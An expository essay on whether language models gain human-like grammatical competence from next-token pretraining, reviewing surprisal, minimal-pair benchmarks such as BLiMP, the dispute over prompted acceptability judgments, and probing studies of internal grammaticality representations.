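# Can human-like linguistic competence emerge from next-token pretraining?

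## What next-token pretraining is and what counts as linguistic competence

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that developers first train to predict what comes next in an enormous body of human writing. These models write fluent English although nobody gives them a grammar or a dictionary, and linguists disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how to interpret that fluency. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "pretraining" and "competence" to mean different things.

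### Predicting the next token

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Of the two English models tested in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 possible tokens and Meta's Llama-3-70B has 128,256. At each position in the text, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that occurred and sends an error signal back through the network to adjust its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*).

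The measure of error is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. Take the opening "The keys to the cabinet", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that a half-trained model gives "are" a probability of 1/4 and "is" a probability of 1/16, with the remainder spread over "were", "in", "that" and everything else. With logarithms to base two, which give surprisal in bits, "are" comes to −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits and "is" to −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. The gap of two bits means that "are" is four times as probable. If the corpus goes on with "are", the loss at that position is 2 bits, and the adjustment makes "are" slightly more probable in contexts of this kind. Should its probability ever reach 1/2, the loss there would fall to 1 bit. For a corpus of N tokens the loss is the average:

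loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token | all the tokens before it)

The surprisal of a sentence is the sum over its tokens.

The formula has no term for grammar. If the corpus had continued with "were", training would have lowered the probability of the grammatical "are" along with that of the ungrammatical "is". A model encodes whatever it does about subject-verb agreement because agreement helps predict text across many sentences.

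Counting neighbouring words is not enough to predict the verb here. The noun next to the verb, "cabinet", is singular, and "keys" is four words back, so a table of four-word sequences never holds "keys" and "are" in the same entry. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report GPT-2's results on a set of such sentences. GPT-2 gave the grammatical verb the higher probability in all cases with a plural subject and in 79 percent of cases with a singular subject. Human accuracy on the task is 85 percent.

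### What the corpus holds, and what comes after it

Pretraining text can include code and mathematics as well as ordinary prose. The training data for the OLMo 2 family of models is public, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources: filtered web pages, two collections of academic papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs with code, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and program code from GitHub. The version with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of this text, vastly more than any child hears. Web pages usually make up most of the training text. In the four mixtures that *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares, general web text makes up between 77 and 100 percent and code at most 12 percent. A web collection of that size contains conversation, fiction and instructions for nearly everything. It also contains grammar guides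 and example sentences that linguists often use, so a test item copied from a textbook may have appeared in the training data.

A model with only this training is a base model. Chatbots are post-trained models, which differ greatly from base models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training for the successor to OLMo 2. The model first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. In post-training, it learned to imitate good answers, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and went through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

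The distinction between the two kinds of model is less clear than their names suggest. Olmo 3 Base is called a base model even though its 100-billion-token stage deliberately included instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning. A clean test of pretraining would use the version saved before that stage. The Olmo team released that version, but some widely used models, such as Qwen 3 32B, have no public base version.

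When a chatbot passes a test of understanding hints, for example, the success may come from pretraining, human feedback, or practice on similar tasks. Mahowald and colleagues warn that claims about models succeeding at "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, often concern models with such further training. It is just as easy to underestimate what a model learned in pretraining. Lupyan (2025) observes in *Large language models have learned to use language* that a base model's surprisals can be used to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, even though the model appears unable to judge the sentence when asked. In his preliminary tests, the ability to distinguish grammaticality from meaningfulness appeared after fine-tuning on a small set of instructions that contained no grammaticality judgments. The instructions more plausibly taught the model to answer questions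 than to recognize English grammar. If so, a base model's failure to answer a question is poor evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Kinds of competence

Grammar concerns which strings of words are well formed. Noam Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* contrasts "John ate a sandwich" with "Sandwich a ate John". Semantics concerns what sentences mean by virtue of their words and structure. Anyone who knows English knows that if Ann sold Ben a bicycle, Ben bought one from her. Pragmatics concerns what a speaker means by using a sentence in a context. When a host offers more wine and a guest replies "I'm driving", the guest has declined, though the words themselves don't mean "no".

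Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky in describing a language by explicit rules that generate its sentences, also distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker manages to do with that knowledge on a given occasion. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, repeats the standard example, "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". Most readers stumble over it because they run short of working memory. With time they can often work it out, which shows that they aren't missing a rule. Katzir argues that models have no such distinction, so when one misreads a sentence, its knowledge is at fault and more time won't help. His example was GPT-3.5, which repeated its error after he told it to think longer. Developers have since trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering,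 which provides something like the extra time, so the contrast now looks less sharp. Word frequency, sentence length and plausibility also affect the probability a base model assigns to a string, as Futrell and Mahowald point out, so a low probability doesn't prove a gap in grammar, just as a reader's stumble doesn't.

Mahowald and colleagues instead divide linguistic competence into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which draws on abilities that are not specifically linguistic: reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social understanding. Semantics involves both, since they count word meanings and how these combine in a sentence as formal, and general conceptual knowledge, the kind also needed to understand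 a picture, as functional. Pragmatics relies heavily on functional competence, because working out why the guest mentioned driving takes knowledge of cars, alcohol and manners.

The evidence for this division comes from neuroscience. Humans process language using a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. In brain scans, this network responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about another person's state of mind. Some stroke patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak or understand language, can still play chess, do sums, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations.

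This evidence about brains is a good reason to score the two kinds of competence separately in a model, but it cannot show that a network trained on text separates them in the same way. Mahowald and colleagues themselves stress that people convey much of their non-linguistic knowledge through language, so a text predictor can learn it. In 2024 they judged that models had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. The judgment about functional competence no longer describes chatbots well, but whether it holds for pretraining alone remains open, because the systems that now reason well have had a great deal of further training.

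### Three readings of the question

The question "Does a pretrained model have human-like competence?" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as if it answered another.

Human-like competence can mean that the model responds as a speaker would, with similar successes and preferably similar mistakes. Test scores bear directly on this.

The question can be about knowledge, meaning whether the model's responses rest on something like the categories a speaker has, such as subject and clause, and carry over to new cases. Good scores do not guarantee this. Nobody thinks a simple model built on counts of short word sequences has a grammar, but Futrell and Mahowald concede that such a model does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one respect, usually one grammatical and one not).

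The question can also be about learning, that is, whether the model acquired its competence from input similar to a person's and by a similar route. Katzir holds that a model that resembles people even remotely should make the distinctions people make after the same amount of text. He calls this a weak requirement because a model could meet it and still differ from humans in every other way.

Philip Resnik, one of the commentators on Futrell and Mahowald's article, has a thought experiment that shows how the readings differ. Suppose aliens arrive, learn to produce language by reading everything humans have ever written, and let us probe their brains. The question is why we should expect the mechanisms we find there to match ours. Futrell and Mahowald appeal to a principle from vision research that the more constraints a problem imposes, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so different systems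 that solve a hard problem should converge. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, because he thinks language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald add that dolphin scientists, whose species hunts by echolocation, would learn a lot from sharks, which hunt by sensing electric fields. That is a good reason to study language models, but it would hold even if models worked nothing like people.

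### Can string statistics capture a grammar?

The oldest objection to statistical models of language concerns knowledge. Chomsky made it famous in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), and his slightly earlier *Three Models* paper sets out its two arguments in more detail.

One argument concerns frequency. Suppose a device assigns each word a probability given the few words before it, by counting in a sample of English. Chomsky compared "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Probably no two neighbouring words in the sentence had ever occurred together, so the device must treat both strings as equally remote from English. Yet speakers read the sentence aloud with normal intonation and the reversed string like a list. Counting longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, because it rules out more and more grammatical sentences as improbable while still allowing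 many ungrammatical strings.

The other concerns memory. "If" requires a later "then", "either" requires a later "or", and each pair can enclose the other. A device that produces sentences from left to right with a fixed number of internal states needs a different state for every sequence of "then"s and "or"s it still has to produce. Chomsky showed that m pending dependencies require at least 2ᵐ states, or 1,024 for ten dependencies. English has no limit on such nesting, so no finite number of states is enough.

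The frequency argument has failed as stated. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig cites a 2001 result by Fernando Pereira, whose model, trained on newspaper text, made the grammatical string about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model and books printed before 1955 and got a factor of about 10,000. Both results depend on smoothing, which gives unseen combinations a small probability instead of zero. Pereira's model also grouped words into categories, so it treated an adjective before a noun as familiar even when that adjective never preceded that noun in its training text.

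The memory argument is sound, but as Norvig says, it applies only to models of the type Chomsky described. A network with a limited context is also, strictly speaking, finite, and so is a brain. Chomsky accepted that a limit on sentence length would make a finite-state grammar possible, but thought it would be too complex to be of interest. The important question about a neural network is therefore whether it represents nesting compactly, which theorems about tables of word sequences do not settle.

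Something does survive from 1957, namely that probability and grammaticality are different things. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. In surprisal that is 49 bits against 55, so the ungrammatical string comes out 64 times more probable, thanks to its commoner words. Hu and colleagues explain such cases by treating a string's probability as the joint product of a message and of whether the speaker expressed it grammatically:

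P(string) = Σ P(string | message, g) · P(g | message) · P(message)

Here g is 1 if the speaker followed the grammar and 0 if not, and the sum runs over possible messages and both values of g. An unlikely message lowers the probability of even a grammatical sentence. The difference in probability between two strings therefore reflects grammar only when they carry nearly the same message, which is the reason for using minimal pairs. The two base models Hu and colleagues tested gave the grammatical member of a pair the higher probability about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers pooled all the sentences and tried to separate good from bad by score, the separation never exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their account predicts this overlap even for a model that has the grammar, but a model without it would also show overlap, so the evidence for grammatical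 knowledge has to come from the pairs.

### The dispute in its present form

In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article with 25 commentaries and a reply. One commentary, *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025), repeats the old objection and calls the models "useless for linguistics". It argues that language is a system inside the mind that recursively builds hierarchical structures, and that those structures determine meaning. A language model, it argues, analyses "flattened" strings of words and is no different in kind from the counts of vowels and consonants that Andrei Markov made from Pushkin's verse in 1913.

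Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that even if every premise about training is true, it does not follow that a network cannot represent hierarchy. Children learn from a continuous stream of sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sound. A probabilistic system can also represent hierarchy, since linguists have long had grammars that build trees and assign probabilities to them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given network does so.

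An experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which the subject and verb were always adjacent. This text fits the rules "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" equally well, but the networks favoured "The key to the cabinets is" over "are", as people do. The result is good evidence that training on strings can produce rules based on grammatical structure, though such training does not always do so. Earlier networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order.

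Bolhuis and colleagues also argue from "impossible" languages, whose rules count word positions and ignore phrases. They say that human brains treat these languages differently from real ones, while models learn both equally well, and they cite two studies in which models did not distinguish English from English reversed. Futrell and Mahowald reply with a study they co-wrote, in which every impossible variant was harder for models than English. They add that in a brain-imaging experiment their critics rely on, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Both descriptions of that experiment can be right, because Bolhuis and colleagues describe which brain areas were active, while Futrell and Mahowald describe how well the participants learned.

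Piantadosi (2024) goes further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He regards the models as theories of language, since fitting their parameters amounts to searching a vast space of possible theories for the one that best predicts the data, and he thinks their success undermines strong claims that grammar is innate. He emphasizes that they train only on text prediction, but his main examples came from ChatGPT in early 2023, and a footnote acknowledges that many applications also use human feedback. Katzir, replying to an earlier version, denies that such models are theories of human cognition. He argues that they learn different things than humans do from the same data and cannot tell unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones. He illustrates this with ChatGPT's answers to direct questions, so neither his examples nor Piantadosi's isolate the effects of pretraining.

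Lupyan judges competence by how language is used and cares little whether models agree with any theory of syntax. He points out that his five-year-old, a highly competent speaker, cannot draw a parse tree either. Futrell and Mahowald place themselves between the camps. They hold that models have learned real grammatical structure and that linguists should study them as model systems, much as vision scientists study artificial networks. They would keep linguistic theory, which they think still describes human language better. They grant that the structures inside models are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as they think a person's would.

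## Judging 80 sentences: do models know what is grammatical?

Linguists usually find out what a speaker knows about grammar by asking whether a sentence sounds right. These acceptability judgments are among their main evidence. Between November 2022 and February 2023, three researchers asked language models the same kind of question, and the models did badly. Other researchers objected that asking was the wrong method, and the two groups have argued ever since about what counts as a model's answer.

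### Asking the models

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) used 80 English sentences, ten for each of eight phenomena, half of them grammatical. Readers tend to miss several of the errors. "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it compares. "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism for a bad trial" is wrong because "ever" needs a negative word in the right structural position, and this "no" is inside a relative clause. Other items nest one clause inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant hired was stolen" (shortened), where "the athlete" has no verb. The remaining phenomena are agreement when a misleading plural noun is nearby, reflexive pronouns, superfluous pronouns, and the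 order of adjectives and of adverbs.

The models were ChatGPT and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each model answered the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence, in random order, for a total of 800 answers. Eighty native speakers answered the same question by pressing a key. Each speaker saw the ten sentences for one phenomenon, also ten times each.

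The models gave the right answer 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Text-davinci-002 scored 59.0 percent, text-davinci-003 55.6 and ChatGPT 57.0, too close together to rank. All three favored "yes", which made up 74.7 percent of their answers. Text-davinci-003 answered "yes" 89.1 percent of the time, so it was almost perfect on the grammatical sentences and far below chance on the ungrammatical ones. No model beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences overall, and agreement was the only phenomenon where the models caught more than half of the errors. People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences but far better on the ungrammatical ones.

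Dentella and colleagues also counted how often answers changed when a sentence was repeated. The models switched about a fifth of the time and did not become more consistent with repetition, whereas people became steadier and more accurate. The researchers argue that a model doesn't get tired or distracted, so if it had the rule, it should be at least as stable as a person. But this overlooks that, at default settings, the software picks each word by a weighted random draw. If "yes" has a probability of 0.88 and "no" 0.12, two draws in a row will differ 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 21 percent of the time, although nothing in the model has changed. The switching shows that the models were not certain, but it is weak evidence that they had no rule at all.

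A bigger difficulty is that all three models were post-trained, so their answers don't show only what pretraining taught them. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written or highly rated text and had trained the other two on human feedback as well. The lean towards "yes" could have come from any of these stages. It was much stronger in text-davinci-003 than in text-davinci-002 (89.1 percent against 60.0), which suggests that feedback may have strengthened it, but ChatGPT was also trained on feedback and fell in between.

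### Measuring probabilities instead

To answer the question, a model needs to know what "grammatically correct" means, which is different from knowing the grammar. Hu and Levy (2023) had already tried to separate the two in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. In a direct measurement, the researcher gives a model "The keys to the cabinet" and reads off its probabilities for "are" and "is". In the prompted version, the researcher puts the same phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and again reads off the probabilities for "are" and "is". If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, the probabilities from the two methods would match.

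Prompted answers did not match direct measurements of string probabilities in the six models Hu and Levy tested. Direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better, and the less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure on a prompt doesn't prove that it lacks a piece of grammar. They suggest that the gap may even reflect a competence–performance distinction in models, with string probabilities as competence and answers to prompts as performance. Katzir, as the previous section described, denies that models have such a distinction. Five of the six models had instruction tuning or other further training, which limits what the study can show about pretraining alone.

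The usual direct test of a model's grammar compares the two sentences of a minimal pair and counts the model as correct if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Alex Warstadt and colleagues published BLiMP (Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Software generated the pairs from templates, so some of the sentences are odd.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give BLiMP results for six fairly recent base models, using the average log probability per token. Overall the models preferred the grammatical sentence in 75 to 80 percent of pairs. The results vary a great deal by phenomenon, as these scores from three of the models show (the examples are simplified):

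| Phenomenon | Example of the contrast | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The cats licked themselves / itself | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Determiner and noun | this book / this books | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Subject and verb | The dogs bark / barks | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| Question word and gap | I know what she bought / what she bought it | 73% | 67% | 77% |
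| "Ever", "any" and negation | Nobody / Somebody has ever left | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| Quantifiers | There was a cat / every cat outside | 75% | 62% | 64% |

The models nearly always get agreement between neighbouring words right, but they make more mistakes on rules that depend on the structure of a whole clause. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Llama-3.2-1B scored 79 percent overall and Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight times as many parameters, scored 78.

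Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, applied the method to the 80 sentences. They paired each sentence with a counterpart that differed only in the feature at issue, and compared the probabilities that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave to the two. Models that had scored below 60 percent when asked whether sentences were grammatical scored at or near 100 percent on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, the sentences with a missing verb, where human participants had scored only 47.1 percent. This shared failure is evidence that the models behave like people, but it leaves open whether they know the rule. Dentella and colleagues can say that people know it and run out of memory, and nobody has shown that the same is true of the models.

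The more surprising a sentence was to the model relative to its counterpart, the fewer people accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so the surprisal differences account for about 55 and 45 percent of the variation in human acceptance (the squared correlations). Part of this is almost automatic, because people mostly accept the good sentences and reject the bad ones. Any model that prefers the good member of each pair will therefore produce a sizeable correlation, even if its surprisal differences don't track which errors people find worse.

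Hu and colleagues further objected that Dentella and colleagues had been too ready to treat human disagreement as error. Participants split into two groups on the sentences with reflexives, one that followed the researchers' labels and one that accepted everything. The supposedly wrong sentences used "themselves" for one person, which many English speakers now do. And 43 percent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key marks as ungrammatical. Hu and colleagues also objected that people had chosen between two keys while the models had written free answers. When they gave models the same instructions as the people, with C for correct and N for not correct, the lean towards "yes" disappeared in all except text-davinci-002. The two older models still performed near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were new to the test, did better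 than the human participants by the original answer key.

### The demand for a cut-off

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered in the same journal with *Reply to Hu et al*, and set out their case at length in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). They warn against three mistakes. The first is inferring a general ability from success on a single task, which is like concluding that a clock works because it happens to show the right time. The second, which they call the human-like paradox, is describing models as human-like on the basis of sentence probabilities, as Hu and colleagues do, when nobody can measure those probabilities in a human brain. The third, which they stress most, is holding people and models to different standards. People had judged sentences one at a time, while the models only had to give a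 grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one.

They also offer a rival explanation. Models may assign grammatical sentences higher probability merely because such sentences are more common on the web. This is plausible for "the dogs bark", where counts of short word sequences would be enough. It is less convincing for long sentences that the researchers made up, which appear nowhere on the web. The model's probabilities for those sentences must depend on some more general pattern that they share with sentences in its training data, and the remaining question is how abstract that pattern is.

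Leivada and colleagues then held the models to the human standard. They argue that if probability reveals grammaticality, sentences above some level of surprisal should be ungrammatical and those below it grammatical. They pooled the single sentences from the 2024 letter and searched for the cut-off that sorted them best. Even though it was chosen to fit these sentences, the cut-off classified only 60 percent correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the 59 and 56 percent the models had scored when asked. The researchers repeated the analysis on probabilities from 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. These probabilities came from Hu and Frank's (2024) *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, which argues that having to answer questions about sentences hides what small models know. The best cut-offs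 classified between 55 and 61 percent correctly, both on the 80-sentence materials and on BLiMP.

Some of their objections concern the scoring. When told to answer C or N, the older models sometimes wrote a new sentence instead. Hu and colleagues left out such replies if they contained neither letter, but counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C". Leivada and colleagues are surely right that nobody would give a human participant credit for that. When all such replies are marked wrong, people again beat the two older models, but not GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. For the newer models, Leivada and colleagues object that the 80 sentences had already been online for months, so they may have been in the training data.

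The same worry applies to a follow-up by the original team, Dentella, Günther and Leivada's *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024), which tested Google's Bard and GPT-4 in September 2023 on the four phenomena that had given models the most trouble. GPT-4 got 80.3 percent right and the human participants 76.1. It was right on 93.5 percent of the grammatical sentences, which implies about 67 percent on the ungrammatical ones, where people did better. It also changed its answer slightly more often than they did, 12.5 percent of the time against 9.6. When the researchers counted only the most common answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference between GPT-4 and people. Within a year of the first test, the claim had weakened from models being "nearly at chance" to GPT-4 making most of its errors on ungrammatical sentences and changing its answers slightly more often than people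 did.

All these chatbots are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date. Wang and colleagues used a much later model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check their materials. It accepted 93.72 percent of 5,000 ordinary sentences and 6.28 percent of 5,000 that software had damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The model seems to have done well, with no bias towards "yes", though the damage was cruder than a missing verb in a nested clause. The two figures also add up to exactly 100, which suggests that the model may have been choosing between paired sentences instead of judging each one separately.

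### How an ungrammatical string can be the likelier one

The failed cut-off looks damaging only if a model that knows the grammar ought to have one. Hu and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that it ought not to, and they derive this from the formula in the previous section, which sums a string's probability over possible messages, each expressed correctly or with an error. They simplify it in three ways. Every message has exactly one grammatical wording. Errors are rare, with a small probability ε that is roughly the same for all messages. And an error usually produces something close to the intended sentence, one of K possible small changes. A grammatical string s then gets nearly all its probability from its own message m, correctly expressed:

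P(grammatical s) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(m)

An ungrammatical string has no message of its own. All its probability comes from errors, mainly single errors in expressing a message whose correct wording is one change away:

P(ungrammatical s) ≈ (ε / K) · P(m)

If both strings come from the same message m, dividing the first line by the second cancels P(m). The grammatical string is then more probable by a factor of about K/ε, however strange the message is. If the strings come from different messages, the message probabilities remain in the ratio.

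Their example uses the eight strings formed by choosing "the" or "a", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Suppose, with invented numbers, that people on Earth talk about our moon 90 percent of the time, about an unspecified moon 9.9 percent, and about several moons 0.1 percent. Suppose also that one sentence in a hundred contains an error, which is equally likely to affect any of the three words.

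| String | Main source of its probability | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | the familiar moon, no error: 0.9 × 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.2 bits |
| The moon emerge (ungrammatical) | the familiar moon, an error in the verb: 0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 3 | 0.003 | 8.4 bits |
| The moons emerge | several moons, no error: 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

"The moon emerge" is about 300 times less probable than "The moon emerges", which expresses the same message. Yet it is three times more probable than "The moons emerge", a grammatical sentence about something people rarely mention. No probability cut-off can therefore separate the two grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical one, even though the speaker in this example knows the grammar perfectly and slips only once in a hundred sentences. GPT-2 also assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge".

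The example also shows that a pair can look minimal and still be misleading. "The moons emerges" is one change away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", but with these numbers it is far more likely to be a garbling of the second. Its probability is therefore also about 0.003, higher than that of its grammatical partner, "The moons emerge". Hu and colleagues exclude such cases by counting two strings as a minimal pair only if the ungrammatical one is a likely garbling of the message that the grammatical one expresses. In practice, researchers have to judge this by eye or by rough measures, so some of the pairs that models get wrong may be badly matched. This is a fair defence of the models, but it would be too convenient as an explanation for every error.

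Hu and colleagues tested the account's three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language. One prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be positively correlated, because the sentences share a message, and that the correlation should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning. The results matched this prediction in both languages. However, this is a weak test, because a simple table of word frequencies would also give similar scores to two sentences that share nearly all their words.

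Acceptability depends on how plausible the message is and on how badly the wording goes wrong. The sentences in a pair are meant to share a message, so the difference in their human ratings should track the difference in their log probabilities. Hu and colleagues tested this with English sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese sentences from a syntax textbook, all with existing ratings from native speakers. They first removed the most dissimilar pairs, because the English set matches a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The two differences correlated in both languages. The theory also predicts a weaker correlation when the paired sentences are further apart in meaning. This held in English, but there was no clear sign of it in Chinese. The researchers suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied too little in closeness,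 that the software may have measured similarity of meaning less well in Chinese, or that Chinese speakers may weigh different things when they judge. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs before any were removed, so its result is weak evidence against the theory, but that leaves only the English result to support this second prediction.

The last prediction is that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap, as Leivada and colleagues found. AUC measures how well the two groups separate. It is the chance that a randomly picked grammatical sentence is more probable than a randomly picked ungrammatical one. In the moon example, the grammatical sentence has a fixed advantage of log₂ 300, or about 8 bits. If the log probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 bits, the AUC is about 0.88. With a standard deviation of 15 bits, it drops to about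 0.65, though the same speaker still gets every well-matched pair right. Real messages vary enormously in probability, which would explain why the English base models got around 80 percent of pairs right but never exceeded an AUC of 0.75, even after Hu and colleagues corrected the scores for sentence length or word frequency.

So the poor cut-off does not show that the models lack grammatical knowledge. It is still unclear why they get 20 percent of the pairs wrong. Those pairs may be faulty, or the models may not have learned some of the rules.

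Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested eight models on 50 sets of sentences. In one set, a sentence about craving "a glass of cold water" also appeared with the endings "cold beer", "water cold", "cold tears" and "cold laptops". If surprisal measured grammaticality, the reversed word order should have caused the largest increase. Instead, semantically odd endings, such as the laptops, consistently had higher surprisal than the ungrammatical ones, and pragmatically odd endings, such as the tears, had about the same surprisal as the ungrammatical ones. They argue that high surprisal doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical, because it can have other causes.

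The analogy is good, but the formula predicts the result. "Water cold" expresses a common message ungrammatically, while "cold laptops" expresses a very rare one grammatically. The experiment refutes the view that a jump in surprisal is a sign of bad grammar whatever else has changed, but defenders of minimal pairs don't hold that view. They compare sentences that are otherwise matched, just as a diner's grimace is evidence about the salt if two dishes differ only in salt.

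### Judging a sentence on its own

The objection is still partly right, because people can tell that something is wrong with a single sentence without comparing it to a corrected version. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit whoever or whatever is being tested, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. That is a good reason to use pairs of sentences to test whether a model knows grammar, but it doesn't justify calling that knowledge human-like if the model can't also judge a sentence on its own.

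Human judgments also have limits. On the four harder phenomena, people agreed with the answer key only 76.1 percent of the time, and they disagreed with one another about "themselves" and about adverbs. Researchers also often have to tell participants to go by how they themselves speak and forget what school taught them. Still, speakers can easily judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, which is impossible to do from the string's probability, even in theory. If a base model can do it too, the information must be somewhere other than in its output probabilities.

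Two studies from 2026 looked for knowledge of grammaticality inside the network. At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, and then converts it into probabilities for the next token. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and old books and damaged copies of them with random insertions, deletions and shuffles. They trained a simple linear classifier, known as a probe, to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the internal state at the last token, then applied it without retraining to sentences that linguists had labelled. When all BLiMP sentences were pooled rather than compared in pairs, the probe reached an AUC between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the base model, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for average log probability. The probe also did better than log probability on a separate collection of about 10,000 single sentences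 and, although its training examples were all English, in most comparisons on sentences in Swedish, Italian, Russian and other languages.

When both sentences were grammatical but one was implausible, probability instead told them apart better than the probe did. The probe responds mainly to how a sentence is put together, while probability also responds to what the sentence describes. The experiment with the cold laptops could not find this separation between grammaticality and plausibility in surprisal.

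Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 pretrained models. They averaged the internal states of a sample of grammatical sentences and those of a sample of ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

θ = average(grammatical) − average(ungrammatical)

After centring the data, they classified a new sentence as grammatical if θ · x > 0, where x is the model's internal state for that sentence. This is the kind of fixed cut-off that Leivada and colleagues asked for, but applied to internal states instead of probability. When the sample consisted of examples from linguistics articles and a textbook, the probe beat a control with shuffled labels on 94 percent of BLiMP's 67 sets in the best model, Qwen3-14B, and on 13 percent in the smallest, which has 14 million parameters.

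To check that the direction did not simply track probability, Li and Kim built it from ungrammatical sentences in the most probable fifth and grammatical sentences in the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should have failed badly, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points for any model. When they tried the probe at different points in a sentence, it detected nothing at the token before an error and began to work at the token where the sentence could no longer be grammatical. Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models now looks wrong as a description of what base models represent.

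Li and Kim consider it settled that models can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, leaving open which distinctions models acquire and how reliably. They have a strong case that the information is present, but the accuracy is modest. It averaged about 67 percent in the five models with the clearest signal, on English sets where the probe worked. A fixed cut-off generally did worse than comparing the sentences in each pair, and some kinds of error went undetected in every model. Pretraining text may also contain linguistics papers with labelled examples, possibly including the BLiMP paper, so the models could have learned something about grammaticality as a topic as well as about grammar.

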